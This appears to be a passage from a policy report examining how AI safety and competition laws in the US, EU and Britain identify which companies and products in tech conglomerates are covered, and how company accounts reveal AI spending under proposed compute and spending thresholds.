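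If both companies are in California and launch the product in Europe, the research company is the provider unless it has excluded use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the product company becomes the provider. A group can therefore choose which company is the provider by adding one clause to an internal contract, but on the Commission's reading it can't end up without a provider. The American definitions don't guarantee that any company in the group counts as the developer.

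The Commission also has a rule, absent from the American laws, for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly, and the indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the research company trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, a sister company could use up to 10^26 operations to adapt it for search without becoming a provider. A sister company that acts on the original provider's behalf isn't a separate modifier, and its work counts as further development of the same model.

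A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which may be before training starts. By then, the group may not have decided which subsidiary will sell the model, and strictly speaking the model has no provider until a company sells it. The parent could notify on behalf of the group.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

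### Own products and purely internal processes

A conglomerate might never sell its model separately and only use it inside its own search engine, as with a version of Gemini that outside developers can't get. Under Recital 97 of the Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider integrates it into its own AI system and puts that system on the market. The law firm Bird & Bird calls this a "rather hidden but significant legal fiction" in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. It closes the most obvious loophole for a company like Alphabet. If separate subsidiaries own the model and the search engine, the Commission's rule for upstream and downstream companies leads to the same result.

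Recital 97, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also contains an exception for a company that uses its own model for "purely internal processes". The duties don't apply if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and the use doesn't affect people's rights. The exception covers few of the uses that make AI valuable to a conglomerate. A model that helps staff search the company's own documents might qualify. A model that ranks advertisements would not, because advertisers pay for the ranking, and a model that screens job applicants would not, because it affects their rights.

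The next sentence of the recital narrows the exception further, since models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Every model that counts as a frontier model under American law is above the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk, so the exception does not cover it unless its provider persuades the Commission that it does not pose systemic risk.

That would settle the matter if recitals were binding, but they only help to interpret the articles. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats coverage of internal use as an open question. The Act applies to those who place general-purpose models on the market, and a company that keeps a model to itself has not clearly done that.

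The argument that the Act covers internal use relies on its rules for AI systems. The Act also applies to providers who put an AI system into service, which includes supplying the system "for own use in the Union". The Act doesn't define supply, but Pistillo infers from other EU product laws that it means making something available. On that view, a group that builds its model into a coding assistant and gives it to its engineers in Dublin has put a system into service. Recital 97 then treats the model inside that system as placed on the market, and the exception for internal processes doesn't apply if the model has systemic risk. Each step is reasonable, but the conclusion relies on a recital to extend an article. This argument also doesn't cover engineers in California, because they aren't using the assistant in the Union.

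Two exclusions in the Act weigh against covering internal use. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. Article 2(6) excludes AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reconciles these provisions by reading the Act to exclude work done before internal deployment but cover internal deployment itself, unless the model's only purpose is research.

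If that is right, a conglomerate has a weaker claim to the research exclusion than a stand-alone laboratory. A laboratory might use an unreleased model only to help design the next one, and could argue that this is scientific research. Once a conglomerate also uses its model to draft contracts for the legal department or fix bugs in an advertising system, research is no longer the model's sole purpose. A group that wants the exclusion would have to keep the model away from most of its staff, and would lose much of the benefit of having it.

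### Stakes and cloud contracts

When an investor owns only part of a developer, it may be unclear whether the two companies are affiliates. If courts borrow the securities definition of control, they will consider both the investor's votes and its contracts with the developer.

Voting control is the easiest kind to assess. Microsoft's stake doesn't let it choose OpenAI's board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints. Court filings reported in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, without voting rights or a board seat. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by then and was a minority shareholder. Those stakes may have changed, but Anthropic's trust and its founders' special share prevent either company from controlling it through votes.

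Contracts are harder because they are mostly secret. The best public account is a January 2025 staff report by the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which draws on documents the agency used its legal power to demand from all five companies. The investors had rights to a share of the developers' revenue and some rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on the investors' cloud services, and the investors could get sensitive technical and business information. The staff raised concerns about competition but did not decide whether any company controlled another.

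Most of these terms do not give the investor control of the developer. A share of revenue gives the investor money, and a spending commitment gives it a large customer. Exclusivity limits where a developer can buy computing or sell its models, but an ordinary supply contract can do that too. A veto over the sale of the company protects the investment, but a veto over the yearly budget or the choice of chief executive would give the investor substantial power over the developer's policy. So would a contract that made the investor the only source of computing and let it refuse capacity for training runs it disliked. A reasonable test is whether the investor could make the developer train or release a model, or stop it from doing so, over the objection of the developer's board.

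By that test Microsoft probably doesn't control OpenAI. The October 2025 deal committed OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, but it also ended Microsoft's right of first refusal to be OpenAI's computing provider. Earlier that year, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority took the view that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of its policy. Material influence is a lower standard than control in British merger law. A legislator who wanted to count Microsoft and OpenAI together would have to use a standard like material influence instead of control.

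A wider definition of affiliate could let companies delay public reports. OpenAI deploys a model when it gives Microsoft access, because Microsoft is a third party. If Microsoft counted as part of the same group, the two companies could argue that Microsoft's use was internal and delay the public report. A wider definition is therefore safer for a size test than for deciding who is a third party, and a law could use a different definition for each.

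European law avoids most of this difficulty because its rules don't depend on control. OpenAI is the upstream provider of the models that Microsoft builds into its products, regardless of ownership. Anthropic remains the provider when Amazon and Google offer Claude models through their clouds. The Commission's closest example is a developer that uploads a model to someone else's online repository and stays responsible for it.

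New York's disclosure statements will show only some ownership stakes. The cut-off is 5 percent for private companies, so OpenAI has to list Microsoft while it is privately held. For public companies the cut-off is 50 percent, so if Anthropic went public, it would have to name Google or Amazon only if one of them owned at least half of it. Regulators looking for influence would also need the contracts, which the law doesn't require companies to disclose.

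### The names on the safety frameworks

Companies began publishing safety frameworks before any law required them to, more often under brand names than the names of legal entities. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025 under their group names. "Amazon" could mean the listed parent or the cloud subsidiary that sells the Nova models. xAI published its 2025 framework under its own name before it joined SpaceX, so that framework could not have settled what the rest of the SpaceX group has to do.

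Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes from Google DeepMind, the laboratory Google formed in 2023 by merging its Brain team with DeepMind, a British company it had bought. Parts of the framework apply beyond the laboratory. For example, one threshold, which Pistillo quotes, concerns a model that could do all the work of any Google research team "focused on improving AI capabilities", so it tests what the model could do for the whole company.

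All five frameworks are organised around models and the harm they might do. This suits conglomerates fairly well, because a commitment about a model can apply in whichever subsidiary runs it, provided that subsidiary is bound by the commitment. A document signed by a laboratory doesn't show that the advertising business is bound. State law only partly solves this problem, because it places the duty to comply with a framework on the developer. It also doesn't require Microsoft's framework to cover the OpenAI models in Microsoft's products, since Microsoft didn't train them.

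The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models raises the same problem. Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A signature by "Google" helps only if the group company that signed is also the provider.

New York's disclosure statement must identify the large frontier developer and every name under which it does business. Registration has already opened, and the deadline is January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Each group will have to decide which company to name. If Google names Google LLC, the subsidiary that runs Search and Cloud, those businesses are part of the developer and can't be third parties to it. If it names only a research subsidiary, the regulator will have to decide whether the rest of the group is part of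 the developer or a third party.

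## Where have competition authorities drawn the line between an AI product and a platform?

Once a regulator knows which company must obey a law, it still has to decide which of the company's products the law covers. Competition authorities have already faced this problem with Google, which built generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code on request) into its search engine while Britain, the United States and the European Union were working out how to limit its power in search. Each had to decide whether rules written for an older service covered newer AI products.

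### AI inside Google Search in Britain

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designate a firm as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. The firm must have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity. Once it is designated, the CMA can make rules about how it runs the activity. The CMA designated Google in general search and search advertising on October 10, 2025, for five years.

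The Act counts the revenue of the whole corporate group but imposes duties on a narrower set of its activities. For the revenue test, the CMA counted all $350 billion that Alphabet earned in 2024. Its draft decision had mistakenly used $304.9 billion, which was the revenue of the Google Services segment alone. The mistake made no difference for a company of Alphabet's size, but a similar one would matter for a company near a threshold.

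The Competition and Markets Authority's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) defines general search as a service that searches the web, possibly along with other sources, and returns information on any subject. The CMA rejected Google's proposal to limit the definition to services whose "primary purpose" is to search the web. It then examined how Google offers each of its products and how people use them.

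This method can split a single product. Google's Programmable Search Engine lets website owners put a Google search box on their own pages. The designation covers a box that the owner sets to search the entire web, but not one that searches only the owner's site, as the box on the British government's website does.

AI Overviews, the AI-written answers on Google's results page, and AI Mode, a tab in Google Search that answers questions at greater length, were easy to classify. Google agreed that both were part of Search and told the CMA that they were "deeply embedded within the Search infrastructure". No respondent to the two consultations asked the CMA to leave them out.

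The Gemini assistant was much harder to classify. It has its own app and website, and Google sells subscriptions to it. For a minority of prompts, Gemini "grounds" its answer by sending its own query to Google Search and using the ranked results, along with other material, to write it. The CMA concluded that Gemini is then a user of Google Search. The designation covers the results that Search sends to Gemini but not the answer Gemini writes from them. The CMA also decided that leading people to Search isn't enough for a product to be covered, since the Chrome browser and Google's smart speakers do that too.

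The evidence on how people use assistants pointed the other way, though weakly. Some people in the CMA's consumer research had begun to use assistants much like a search engine, and didn't always separate searching from writing. For example, someone might ask for a CV template and then for help filling it in. In a survey, between 5 and 9 percent of consumers used an assistant frequently or most often to find a product, a simple fact or a particular website. But the main assistants together received only 5 to 10 percent as many prompts as Google received searches, and Gemini's share was below 1 percent.

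The CMA acknowledged that the technical evidence and the evidence about users were "to some extent in tension", and it left Gemini out for now. It promised to consult the public before adding Gemini, and it could add only the uses that amount to general search or search advertising. It would need a new investigation to cover AI assistants as a separate service.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, had objected to this reasoning at the draft stage. Its concerns in *KGI Comments on SMS Investigation into Google's General Search Services* (2025) included the treatment of Gemini as a regular "user" of Google Search. The institute also warned that Google could easily change several of the facts on which the CMA relied, such as branding and subscriptions. The objection seems right, because Google alone decides what its own products get from Search, whereas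 an outside customer has a contract. American safety laws leave a similar doubt about whether a sister company is a third party.

### British rules since the designation

The CMA can still restrict Gemini, even though it left Gemini out of the designation. The Act lets the CMA stop a designated firm from using its power in one activity to favour its other products, and its first rule for Google does this. Publishers had complained that they had too little control over how Google's AI used articles collected by its search crawler. Google must now let them prevent those articles from being used to train or ground its generative AI.

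The Competition and Markets Authority's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated June 3, 2026, divides Google's AI products into two groups. "Search generative AI features" include AI Overviews and AI Mode. "Broader generative AI services" include Gemini and Vertex AI, through which businesses build on Google's models. Both definitions also cover "the models used to generate responses in them". Google therefore has duties concerning Gemini's training even though Gemini is not a designated product.

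The Competition and Markets Authority's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) reports that Google resisted drawing lines inside Search, arguing that it was one integrated product and that AI Overviews and AI Mode were increasingly working as a single experience. Google also objected to letting publishers withhold articles from fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. It said that it used the same models for other work, such as ranking search results, and that this work could suffer.

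Google later confirmed that it could exclude withheld articles when fine-tuning models that it uses only for AI answers in search. It could not remove articles that were already in those models, and the CMA accepted this limit. A regulator can therefore separate some of the models inside a search engine, but it has to do so before training to control what goes into them.

The CMA also dropped a plan to make Google list every product that the publisher controls cover, because Google would have had to update the list too often. Google must instead describe each control's scope in general terms. Most of the rule took effect on December 3, 2026, and controls for individual pages are due in March 2027.

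A separate proposal from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) would let AI assistants compete to be the default search service. *CMA strengthens proposals allowing people choice over their search service* (2026) describes a screen where people who use Android phones or Chrome would choose a search service, and assistants that met certain criteria could appear on it. Google is contesting the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026). The CMA published the responses in late October and expected to decide by the end of the year.

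If the CMA's plan for new screens goes ahead, ChatGPT could appear on them as a search service while Gemini remains outside the general search designation. The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, wants the CMA to keep assistants off the screens until the designation includes Gemini. The CMA can treat the two assistants differently without contradiction, since it said that its finding on Gemini implied nothing about other assistants. But it justifies the new screens by the growing number of people who search with assistants, and it said that such growth was one of the factors that could bring Gemini into the designation.

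### The American search judgment

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising. Generative AI was virtually absent from the market when the case began in 2020, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025), but it was one of Mehta's main concerns by the remedies stage.

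In his September 2025 opinion, which Constellation Research quotes, Mehta wrote that tens of millions of people used chatbots for information they had previously sought through internet search. He thought chatbots were "not yet close to replacing" search engines, but noted that the industry expected them to gain more search-like features. He extended the remedies to chatbots although they were outside the markets that Google had monopolised.

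*Antitrust* (Picker, 2025), a set of University of Chicago course materials, reprints the main terms. Google may not make payments for placing one of its apps conditional on placing another, or on keeping an app in place for more than a year. It also may not stop a partner from distributing a rival search engine, browser or generative AI product. The payment terms apply by name to Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, while the protection for rivals covers whole classes of product. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome.

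Judge Amit Mehta wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance in search to AI, according to the consultancy FGS Global's *Antitrust Alert*. For the same reason, he let generative AI firms qualify for the search data that Google must share with competitors. He also told Google to widen the definition of Google Assistant to cover AI products still in development.

The general definition of a generative AI product was harder to settle. Google (2025) argued in a brief that its own definitions followed the court's opinion and that the government's would bring in other Google products. A definition covering everything that uses a generative model would include Gmail's email-drafting tool, which doesn't compete with any search engine. If the definition covered only products that people use to find information, someone would have to decide how much searching an assistant must do to qualify.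 Mehta's reasons favour the narrower definition, because he was worried about products that might replace search.

The court entered its final judgment on December 5, 2025, and the terms last six years. Mehta only had to conclude that Google could use its hold on search to help Gemini win, whereas the CMA would have to find that Gemini is a search engine before adding it to the designation. Mehta's finding is easier to make, but it relies on a prediction about how people will use chatbots over those six years.

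### The EU's list of services

The European Union's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The European Commission designates a gatekeeper for particular services, and its 2026 report on the Act counts 23 designated services. Each must be of a kind listed in the Act, such as search engines, operating systems, browsers, virtual assistants or cloud computing. In 2025, the Commission removed a service from a designation for the first time when it released Marketplace, Meta's site for buying and selling goods, at Meta's request. Meta's other designated services remained covered by the Act.

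The EU's Digital Markets Act does not list generative AI as a core platform service. On the most natural reading of the Act, AI Overviews are covered as part of Google Search, which is already designated. The Gemini app would need its own designation, probably as a virtual assistant or a search engine, and the Commission would have to find that it was an important gateway to customers. The EU would probably reach the same result as Britain, covering AI Overviews but not the app, unless the app grew large enough to qualify by itself.

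The Commission's recent cloud computing decisions show how AI can count towards a designation without being designated itself. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether the Act should cover Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. Neither met the Act's numerical thresholds (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Those thresholds include 45 million monthly end users in the EU, which a service sold mainly to businesses can easily miss. But the Act also lets the Commission designate a service after a wider assessment of its importance.

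The European Commission designated Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure under the Digital Markets Act on December 8, 2026. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives the reasons. AWS and Azure are the largest cloud providers in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades, and their proprietary features make it hard for customers to leave. Large investments in AI services reinforce these advantages, because customers increasingly need AI to run their own services.

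Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply with the Digital Markets Act. Their duties include letting customers move data out of their clouds and switch between software services offered through them (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*). Amazon said it would challenge the gatekeeper decision in court, and Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google Cloud (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*). The Commission is still investigating whether the Act's existing duties suit cloud services. *Digital Markets Act*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, lists bundling and poor interoperability between clouds among the practices under investigation.

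Azure's designation regulates a platform that sells OpenAI's models, but it doesn't make OpenAI a gatekeeper. Likewise, AWS's designation doesn't make Anthropic a gatekeeper, even though Anthropic sells Claude through AWS.

### Function, component or dependence

These authorities drew on three ways of classifying an AI product. The first is by function, meaning what people use it for. The second is by whether it shares a technical component, such as a search index or a model, with the regulated service. The third is by commercial dependence, meaning whether the product gets customers, data or distribution because other people can't do without the platform.

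Suppose an assistant answers 100 million questions a day on a company's search page and another 20 million in a separate app, using the same model for both. In 6 million of the app's questions, people request information they could have looked up on the web. In the rest, they request things like letters and computer code. The app uses the company's search index for 2 million of its answers.

| Line drawn by | Answers on the search page | Answers in the app |
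| --- | --- | --- |
| Function: do people use it to look things up? | 100 million covered | 6 million covered |
| Component: does the answer use the search index? | 100 million covered | 2 million covered |
| Component: does the answer come from the shared model? | 100 million covered | 20 million covered |
| Dependence: does the app benefit from the search engine's power? | 100 million covered | All 20 million or none |

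All the tests cover the search page, so nobody argued about AI Overviews. (The table assumes that every answer on the search page uses the index.) The tests give different results only for the app.

A test based on function comes closest to the concerns of competition law, since products compete when people can use one in place of another. But the company would have to sort millions of prompts to apply the test exactly, and many would be hard to classify, such as a request for a CV template that turns into a request for help with the writing. The count would also change as people's habits changed, even if the company did nothing.

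Components are easier to check, because the company's logs should record which answers used the index, but choosing the component is difficult. The CMA focused on the search infrastructure and left Gemini out because, even when Gemini consults Search, it combines the results with other material into its own reply. By that reasoning, even the 2 million answers that use the index would fall outside. If the CMA had looked for a shared model, it might well have included Gemini, since Google launched AI Mode on a version of the Gemini model. Engineers can also change the result of a component test without changing the app's answers, by storing copies of common search results in the app's own database so that it consults the index less often.

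An AI app can benefit from other businesses' dependence on the company's platform, however the company builds the app. A publisher that relies on traffic from the search page can't easily block the search crawler, so its articles would also reach the model behind the app unless a rule let it refuse. The CMA's June rule addresses this problem, and the American judgment addresses a similar one in app distribution. But dependence takes time to prove. The Commission needed almost thirteen months for AWS and Azure, and a company can then dispute the economic evidence in court.

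### Lines that suit safety law

A model that can help someone make a biological weapon has that ability both on the search page and in the app. Filters may make the ability harder to use in one place than in the other, but the 6 million questions that look like searches are no better guide to the danger than the other 14 million. A safety law should therefore treat the shared model as the component it regulates, as American compute thresholds already do.

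Market evidence would be misleading for identifying dangerous models. Gemini's small share of search queries was a good reason to leave it out of a rule about power in search, but a dangerous model may have few users. A model used only internally has no customers, and no outside business depends on it, so a test based on what a product does for the public would not cover it, and neither would a test based on commercial dependence.

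The CMA's wording about models is still worth copying. Its definitions start with products and then add the models behind them. A safety law could instead start with the model and extend the developer's duties to every product in the group that uses it, whichever subsidiary sells that product. The law would also have to cover fine-tuned versions, because Google's discussions with the CMA suggest that a conglomerate may use some models in only one product.

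What a product does would still matter after the law had settled which models it covered. An assistant that can run code and send emails gives a model more ways to do harm than a search page that displays a paragraph, so the developer should assess the two separately. A law that made the developer test only the model on its own could miss risks that appear when a sister company connects the model to customers' accounts.

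A regulator might hesitate to stop the use of a model if thousands of businesses had built their services on it through one cloud, because withdrawing it overnight could do a lot of damage. A duty to let customers switch to another model would make such an order easier to give. The Commission has imposed a similar duty on AWS and Azure for software services, to protect competition.

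## Can company accounts show what a conglomerate spends on and earns from AI?

A regulator would need dollar amounts to apply the FRONTIER Act's spending test or to charge a fee on AI income, and knowing which products use a model doesn't provide them. Listed companies already publish audited accounts that divide their results by business, so a regulator would probably look there first. For the biggest groups, the accounts show that AI spending is above the proposed thresholds, but they don't give the amount. They contain even less about what AI earns.

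### How a company chooses its segments

American companies follow ASC 280, a 1997 section of the US accounting rules. Companies in the EU and many other countries follow IFRS 8, an international standard with nearly the same wording. Both base a company's segments on how management runs it. A part of a company is an operating segment if it does business that can earn revenue, has separate financial information, and has its results regularly reviewed by the "chief operating decision maker" to decide where to put money and staff. At Alphabet, that person is the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

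The company must report a segment separately once it reaches 10 percent of the combined revenue, profit or assets of all the segments. The reported segments must together bring in at least 75 percent of the company's revenue from outside customers. The company may merge segments that are economically similar.

Before 1997, American companies had to divide their results by industry, and many large ones claimed to be in only one. Segments now follow the reports the chief executive receives. This approach is harder to abuse, because a company that wants to hide a business from investors would have to leave it out of those reports too. But a reorganisation can change the segments, and two groups doing identical AI work can report it differently.

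A laboratory may not be a segment. Under both standards, some parts of a company need not count as segments, such as corporate headquarters and departments that earn little or no revenue. A laboratory that builds models for its sister businesses and sells nothing fits that description, however much it spends. If it planned to sell its models, it could be a segment even before its first sale.

The standards also let the company report a segment's profit using whatever measure its chief executive uses, provided that it reconciles the total with the accounts of the whole group. A company that charges shared costs to its segments must divide them on a reasonable basis, but neither standard prescribes one.

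A recent rule change requires American companies to publish the main segment expenses that they regularly report to the chief executive. Alphabet now publishes two expense lines for each Google segment, neither of which separates out AI. In 2025, for example, Google Cloud's costs were $22.1 billion for employee compensation and $22.7 billion for everything else, including its share of data centre costs.

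### Where five groups put their AI work

| Group | Segments | Where the cost of general AI models goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Google Services, Google Cloud, Other Bets | Largely outside the segments |
| Microsoft | Productivity and Business Processes, Intelligent Cloud, More Personal Computing | Spread across all three |
| Amazon | North America, International, Amazon Web Services | Mainly Amazon Web Services and North America |
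| Meta | Family of Apps, Reality Labs | Mainly Family of Apps |
| SpaceX | Space, Connectivity, AI | The AI segment, together with X |

Alphabet comes closest to showing frontier model development separately, because it reports that work under Alphabet-level activities. This category, formerly called "Corporate Costs, Unallocated" according to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, lost $9.2 billion in 2023, $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. It also includes philanthropy, severance pay, some fines, some finance and legal staff, and the results of currency hedging.

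Alphabet's figures let an outsider calculate the most that the general AI models in this category could have cost in 2025. Subtracting the costs of the two Google segments and Other Bets from the group's total costs leaves $16.6 billion. Alphabet's total AI costs could be higher, since the category holds only "certain" shared AI research. The cost of adapting Gemini to Search presumably sits in Google Services, and Waymo's costs are in Other Bets. A rise in costs may also have little to do with AI work. The 2025 loss in Other Bets included a $2.1 billion pay charge that came from a new estimate of the value of Waymo's stock.

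The $16.6 billion also excludes most of what Alphabet spent on new machines. The group spent $91.4 billion on capital projects in 2025, mainly on technical infrastructure, but recorded $21.1 billion of depreciation, the part of the cost of past purchases that it charges against each year's profit. Alphabet doesn't use asset figures to evaluate its segments, and its segment tables don't divide the $91.4 billion among them.

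Microsoft's costs are harder to trace. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft attributes higher operating expenses in all three segments to computing capacity for research, AI talent and data "to support product development that benefits the entire portfolio". So the segment that sells Windows and the Xbox pays for part of Microsoft's AI research. Total research and development costs of $35.6 billion include AI training, but also the pay of everyone who develops any Microsoft product.

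The same report contains a more detailed table of revenue by product. GeekWire (2026) calls it the clearest view of Microsoft's business, because products like Azure and LinkedIn are mostly hidden within the three segments. The table has categories for search advertising and Microsoft 365, but none for AI.

Microsoft publishes a figure for AI revenue separately from its segment results. In its results for the quarter to March 2026, Microsoft (2026) put the annual "run rate" of its AI business at more than $37 billion, up 123 percent in a year, which implies about $17 billion a year earlier. A run rate is a short period's revenue scaled up to a full year. No accounting standard defines an "AI business", so Microsoft decides which products to include. It now has good reason to include more of them, because investors like to see AI growing, but it would have good reason to include fewer if a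 government charged a fee on the figure.

Amazon divides its retail business into two geographic segments and reports Amazon Web Services (AWS) as a third. It assigns technology costs to segments mostly by usage and records no sales between them. So when Amazon's shopping assistant runs on AWS machines, the accounts contain no internal sale from which an outsider could estimate the cost.

Almost all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising. A better AI model appears in its accounts as higher advertising revenue in Family of Apps, the segment that includes Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase the model caused.

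SpaceX is the only one of the five with a segment named AI. The segment lost $6.35 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceX's IPO*, which labels these results "xAI" although they also include the social network X. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that the segment's revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 was about a third less than Twitter alone had once generated in a quarter.

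Excluding X's advertising, SpaceX's "AI" segment brought in 6.7 percent of the company's 2025 revenue, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. That is about $1.25 billion, so roughly three-fifths of the segment's revenue was advertising.

The segment also rents out data centres. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for access to the Colossus sites, according to The Innovation Attorney, a newsletter. That is $15 billion a year, nearly five times the segment's 2025 revenue. Rent from Anthropic, whose models compete with Grok, could soon be the segment's largest source of income. The SpaceX prospectus doesn't report Grok subscriptions or API access to xAI's models separately from the segment's other revenue, according to the same newsletter.

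### What the FRONTIER Act counts as spending

The spending test in the FRONTIER Act avoids some of these problems. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives counts amounts "paid or incurred" that are "attributable to" AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, "without regard to whether such amounts are expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized". A company expenses a cost by charging all of it against that year's profit, and capitalises it by recording an asset and charging the cost over several years.

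Ignoring the difference between capital spending and expenses stops a group from shrinking its total by treating chips as long-lived assets. It can also make the total much larger than the expenses in the accounts. Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 was more than four times its depreciation.

The bill counts payments in full, but only if they were made in the last 36 months. If a group buys a $12 billion data centre in one month, the AI share of the price counts for three years and then drops out all at once, even if the data centre is still training models. The group could therefore leave the strictest tier without changing its work.

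The word "attributable" is a harder problem, because the bill doesn't define how to attribute a cost that several businesses share or require the Under Secretary to write a rule on it. Each group would therefore choose its own method, and the government would have to challenge it afterwards.

The list of activities also leaves out serving, the computing that a finished model uses to answer customers. The same chips often do both development and serving, and some work has features of both. For example, a finished model may write millions of answers that engineers then use to train its successor. This looks like serving in the machine logs, but its purpose is development.

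The definition also does not require the AI to be the spender's own. Anthropic's rent for Colossus is plainly a development cost to the extent that Anthropic trains models there. SpaceX's payments for the same chips are arguably "attributable" to training too, so the same training could count towards both companies' totals. SpaceX would answer that those payments belong to a rental business. This matters more for cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which buy enormous numbers of chips for customers.

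Dean Ball, who proposed a spending trigger with Ramakrishnan, wrote a narrower definition in a draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). It would count spending that is recognised under US accounting rules and "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research, but not general overhead. The limit to "frontier" research excludes Waymo and the software that ranks advertisements, both of which the FRONTIER Act appears to include.

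But the word "predominantly" means that each cost counts either in full or not at all. If frontier research used 40 percent of a data centre, none of the centre's cost would count, and if it used 60 percent, all of it would. The total would then depend heavily on whether the test applied to a whole data centre, a building or a single rack of chips. The draft also gives a new developer 120 days to publish its safety framework, starting when its audited financial statements first recognise spending above the threshold. A conglomerate whose statements have no line for frontier AI research could argue that the 120 days had never started.

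Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* for counting everything a developer spends on a project's technical work, including discarded versions and models built only to teach another model. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported development cost of less than $6 million left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the more capable model that helped teach it.

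They would let developers exclude activities that only reduce risk, so that a company close to a threshold has no reason to cut its testing. The FRONTIER Act would instead count security and evaluation towards the total. The difference probably matters little to a group spending $10 billion. If such work were excluded, developers would label as much as possible as safety research, and someone would have to check those labels.

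### Dividing the cost of one data centre

Suppose a group has spent $3 billion over 36 months on AI researchers, data and outside contractors, and another $12 billion on a data centre that its researchers share with its advertising and cloud businesses. The spending threshold for the strictest tier is $10 billion, so the group reaches it if at least $7 billion of the data centre spending, about 58 percent, is attributed to AI development.

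Alphabet allocates its shared costs "generally based on usage, headcount, or revenue". The table applies those three methods to the imaginary group, along with a fourth that counts only the extra cost that AI development caused.

| Method | Facts assumed | AI share of the data centre | Total AI spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | The laboratory sells nothing | 0% | $3.0 billion |
| Headcount | The laboratory has 10% of the staff who use the data centre | 10% | $4.2 billion |
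| Usage | Research takes 40% of machine-hours | 40% | $7.8 billion |
| Extra cost | Without AI research, the group would have built a $3.6 billion data centre | 70% | $11.4 billion |

Revenue and headcount are poor bases for dividing shared computing costs, because a small laboratory with no customers can use more computing than the rest of the group combined. It is harder to choose between usage and the extra cost the laboratory creates. A large training run needs many chips at the same time, so the group built a bigger data centre than its other businesses needed. Those businesses use the spare machines between runs, which lowers the laboratory's share of usage. An accountant could in good faith assign the laboratory either 40 percent of the cost, which would put the group below the threshold, or 70 percent, which would put it above.

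Research's share of usage can also change when the research hasn't. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot assistants since the start of the year, which means more work from the same machines. Suppose the imaginary group did this for its products, and demand for them stayed the same. Products that took 60 machine-hours out of every 100 would now take 15, while research would still take 40, or 73 percent of the 55 hours used. If that had been true for all 36 months, the group's total would be $11.7 billion. In practice, demand would probably grow to use some of the freed machines.

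Under Ball's wording, the same group's total could be $3 billion or $15 billion, depending on whether AI took 40 or 70 percent of the data centre. The group would exceed Ball's $1 billion threshold either way, but the wording would work badly with a threshold between those two totals.

### How companies behave near a threshold

Economists have studied how firms respond when a reported number determines how the government or investors treat them. The closest parallel to the spending test is a Chinese tax cut examined in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021). It lowered the tax rate on profits from 25 to 15 percent for qualifying firms, which had to spend at least 3, 4 or 6 percent of their sales on research, depending on their size.

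Using tax records, the economists found that many firms reported research spending just above the minimum. The firms' other administrative expenses, which are the easiest costs to relabel as research, fell at the same point, as one would expect if some of the reported research was ordinary overhead. The economists estimated that relabelling accounted for about 24 percent of reported research.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a group would instead want to report less AI spending. The Chinese firms were mostly far smaller than Alphabet, and they stood to save 40 percent of their tax bill. A large technology group would gain less by avoiding the strictest tier, since it would mainly be spared the cost and intrusion of having a licensed organisation check its safeguards. Relabelling on the Chinese scale therefore seems unlikely, though companies have more discretion over how to classify the costs of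 a shared data centre than over office expenses.

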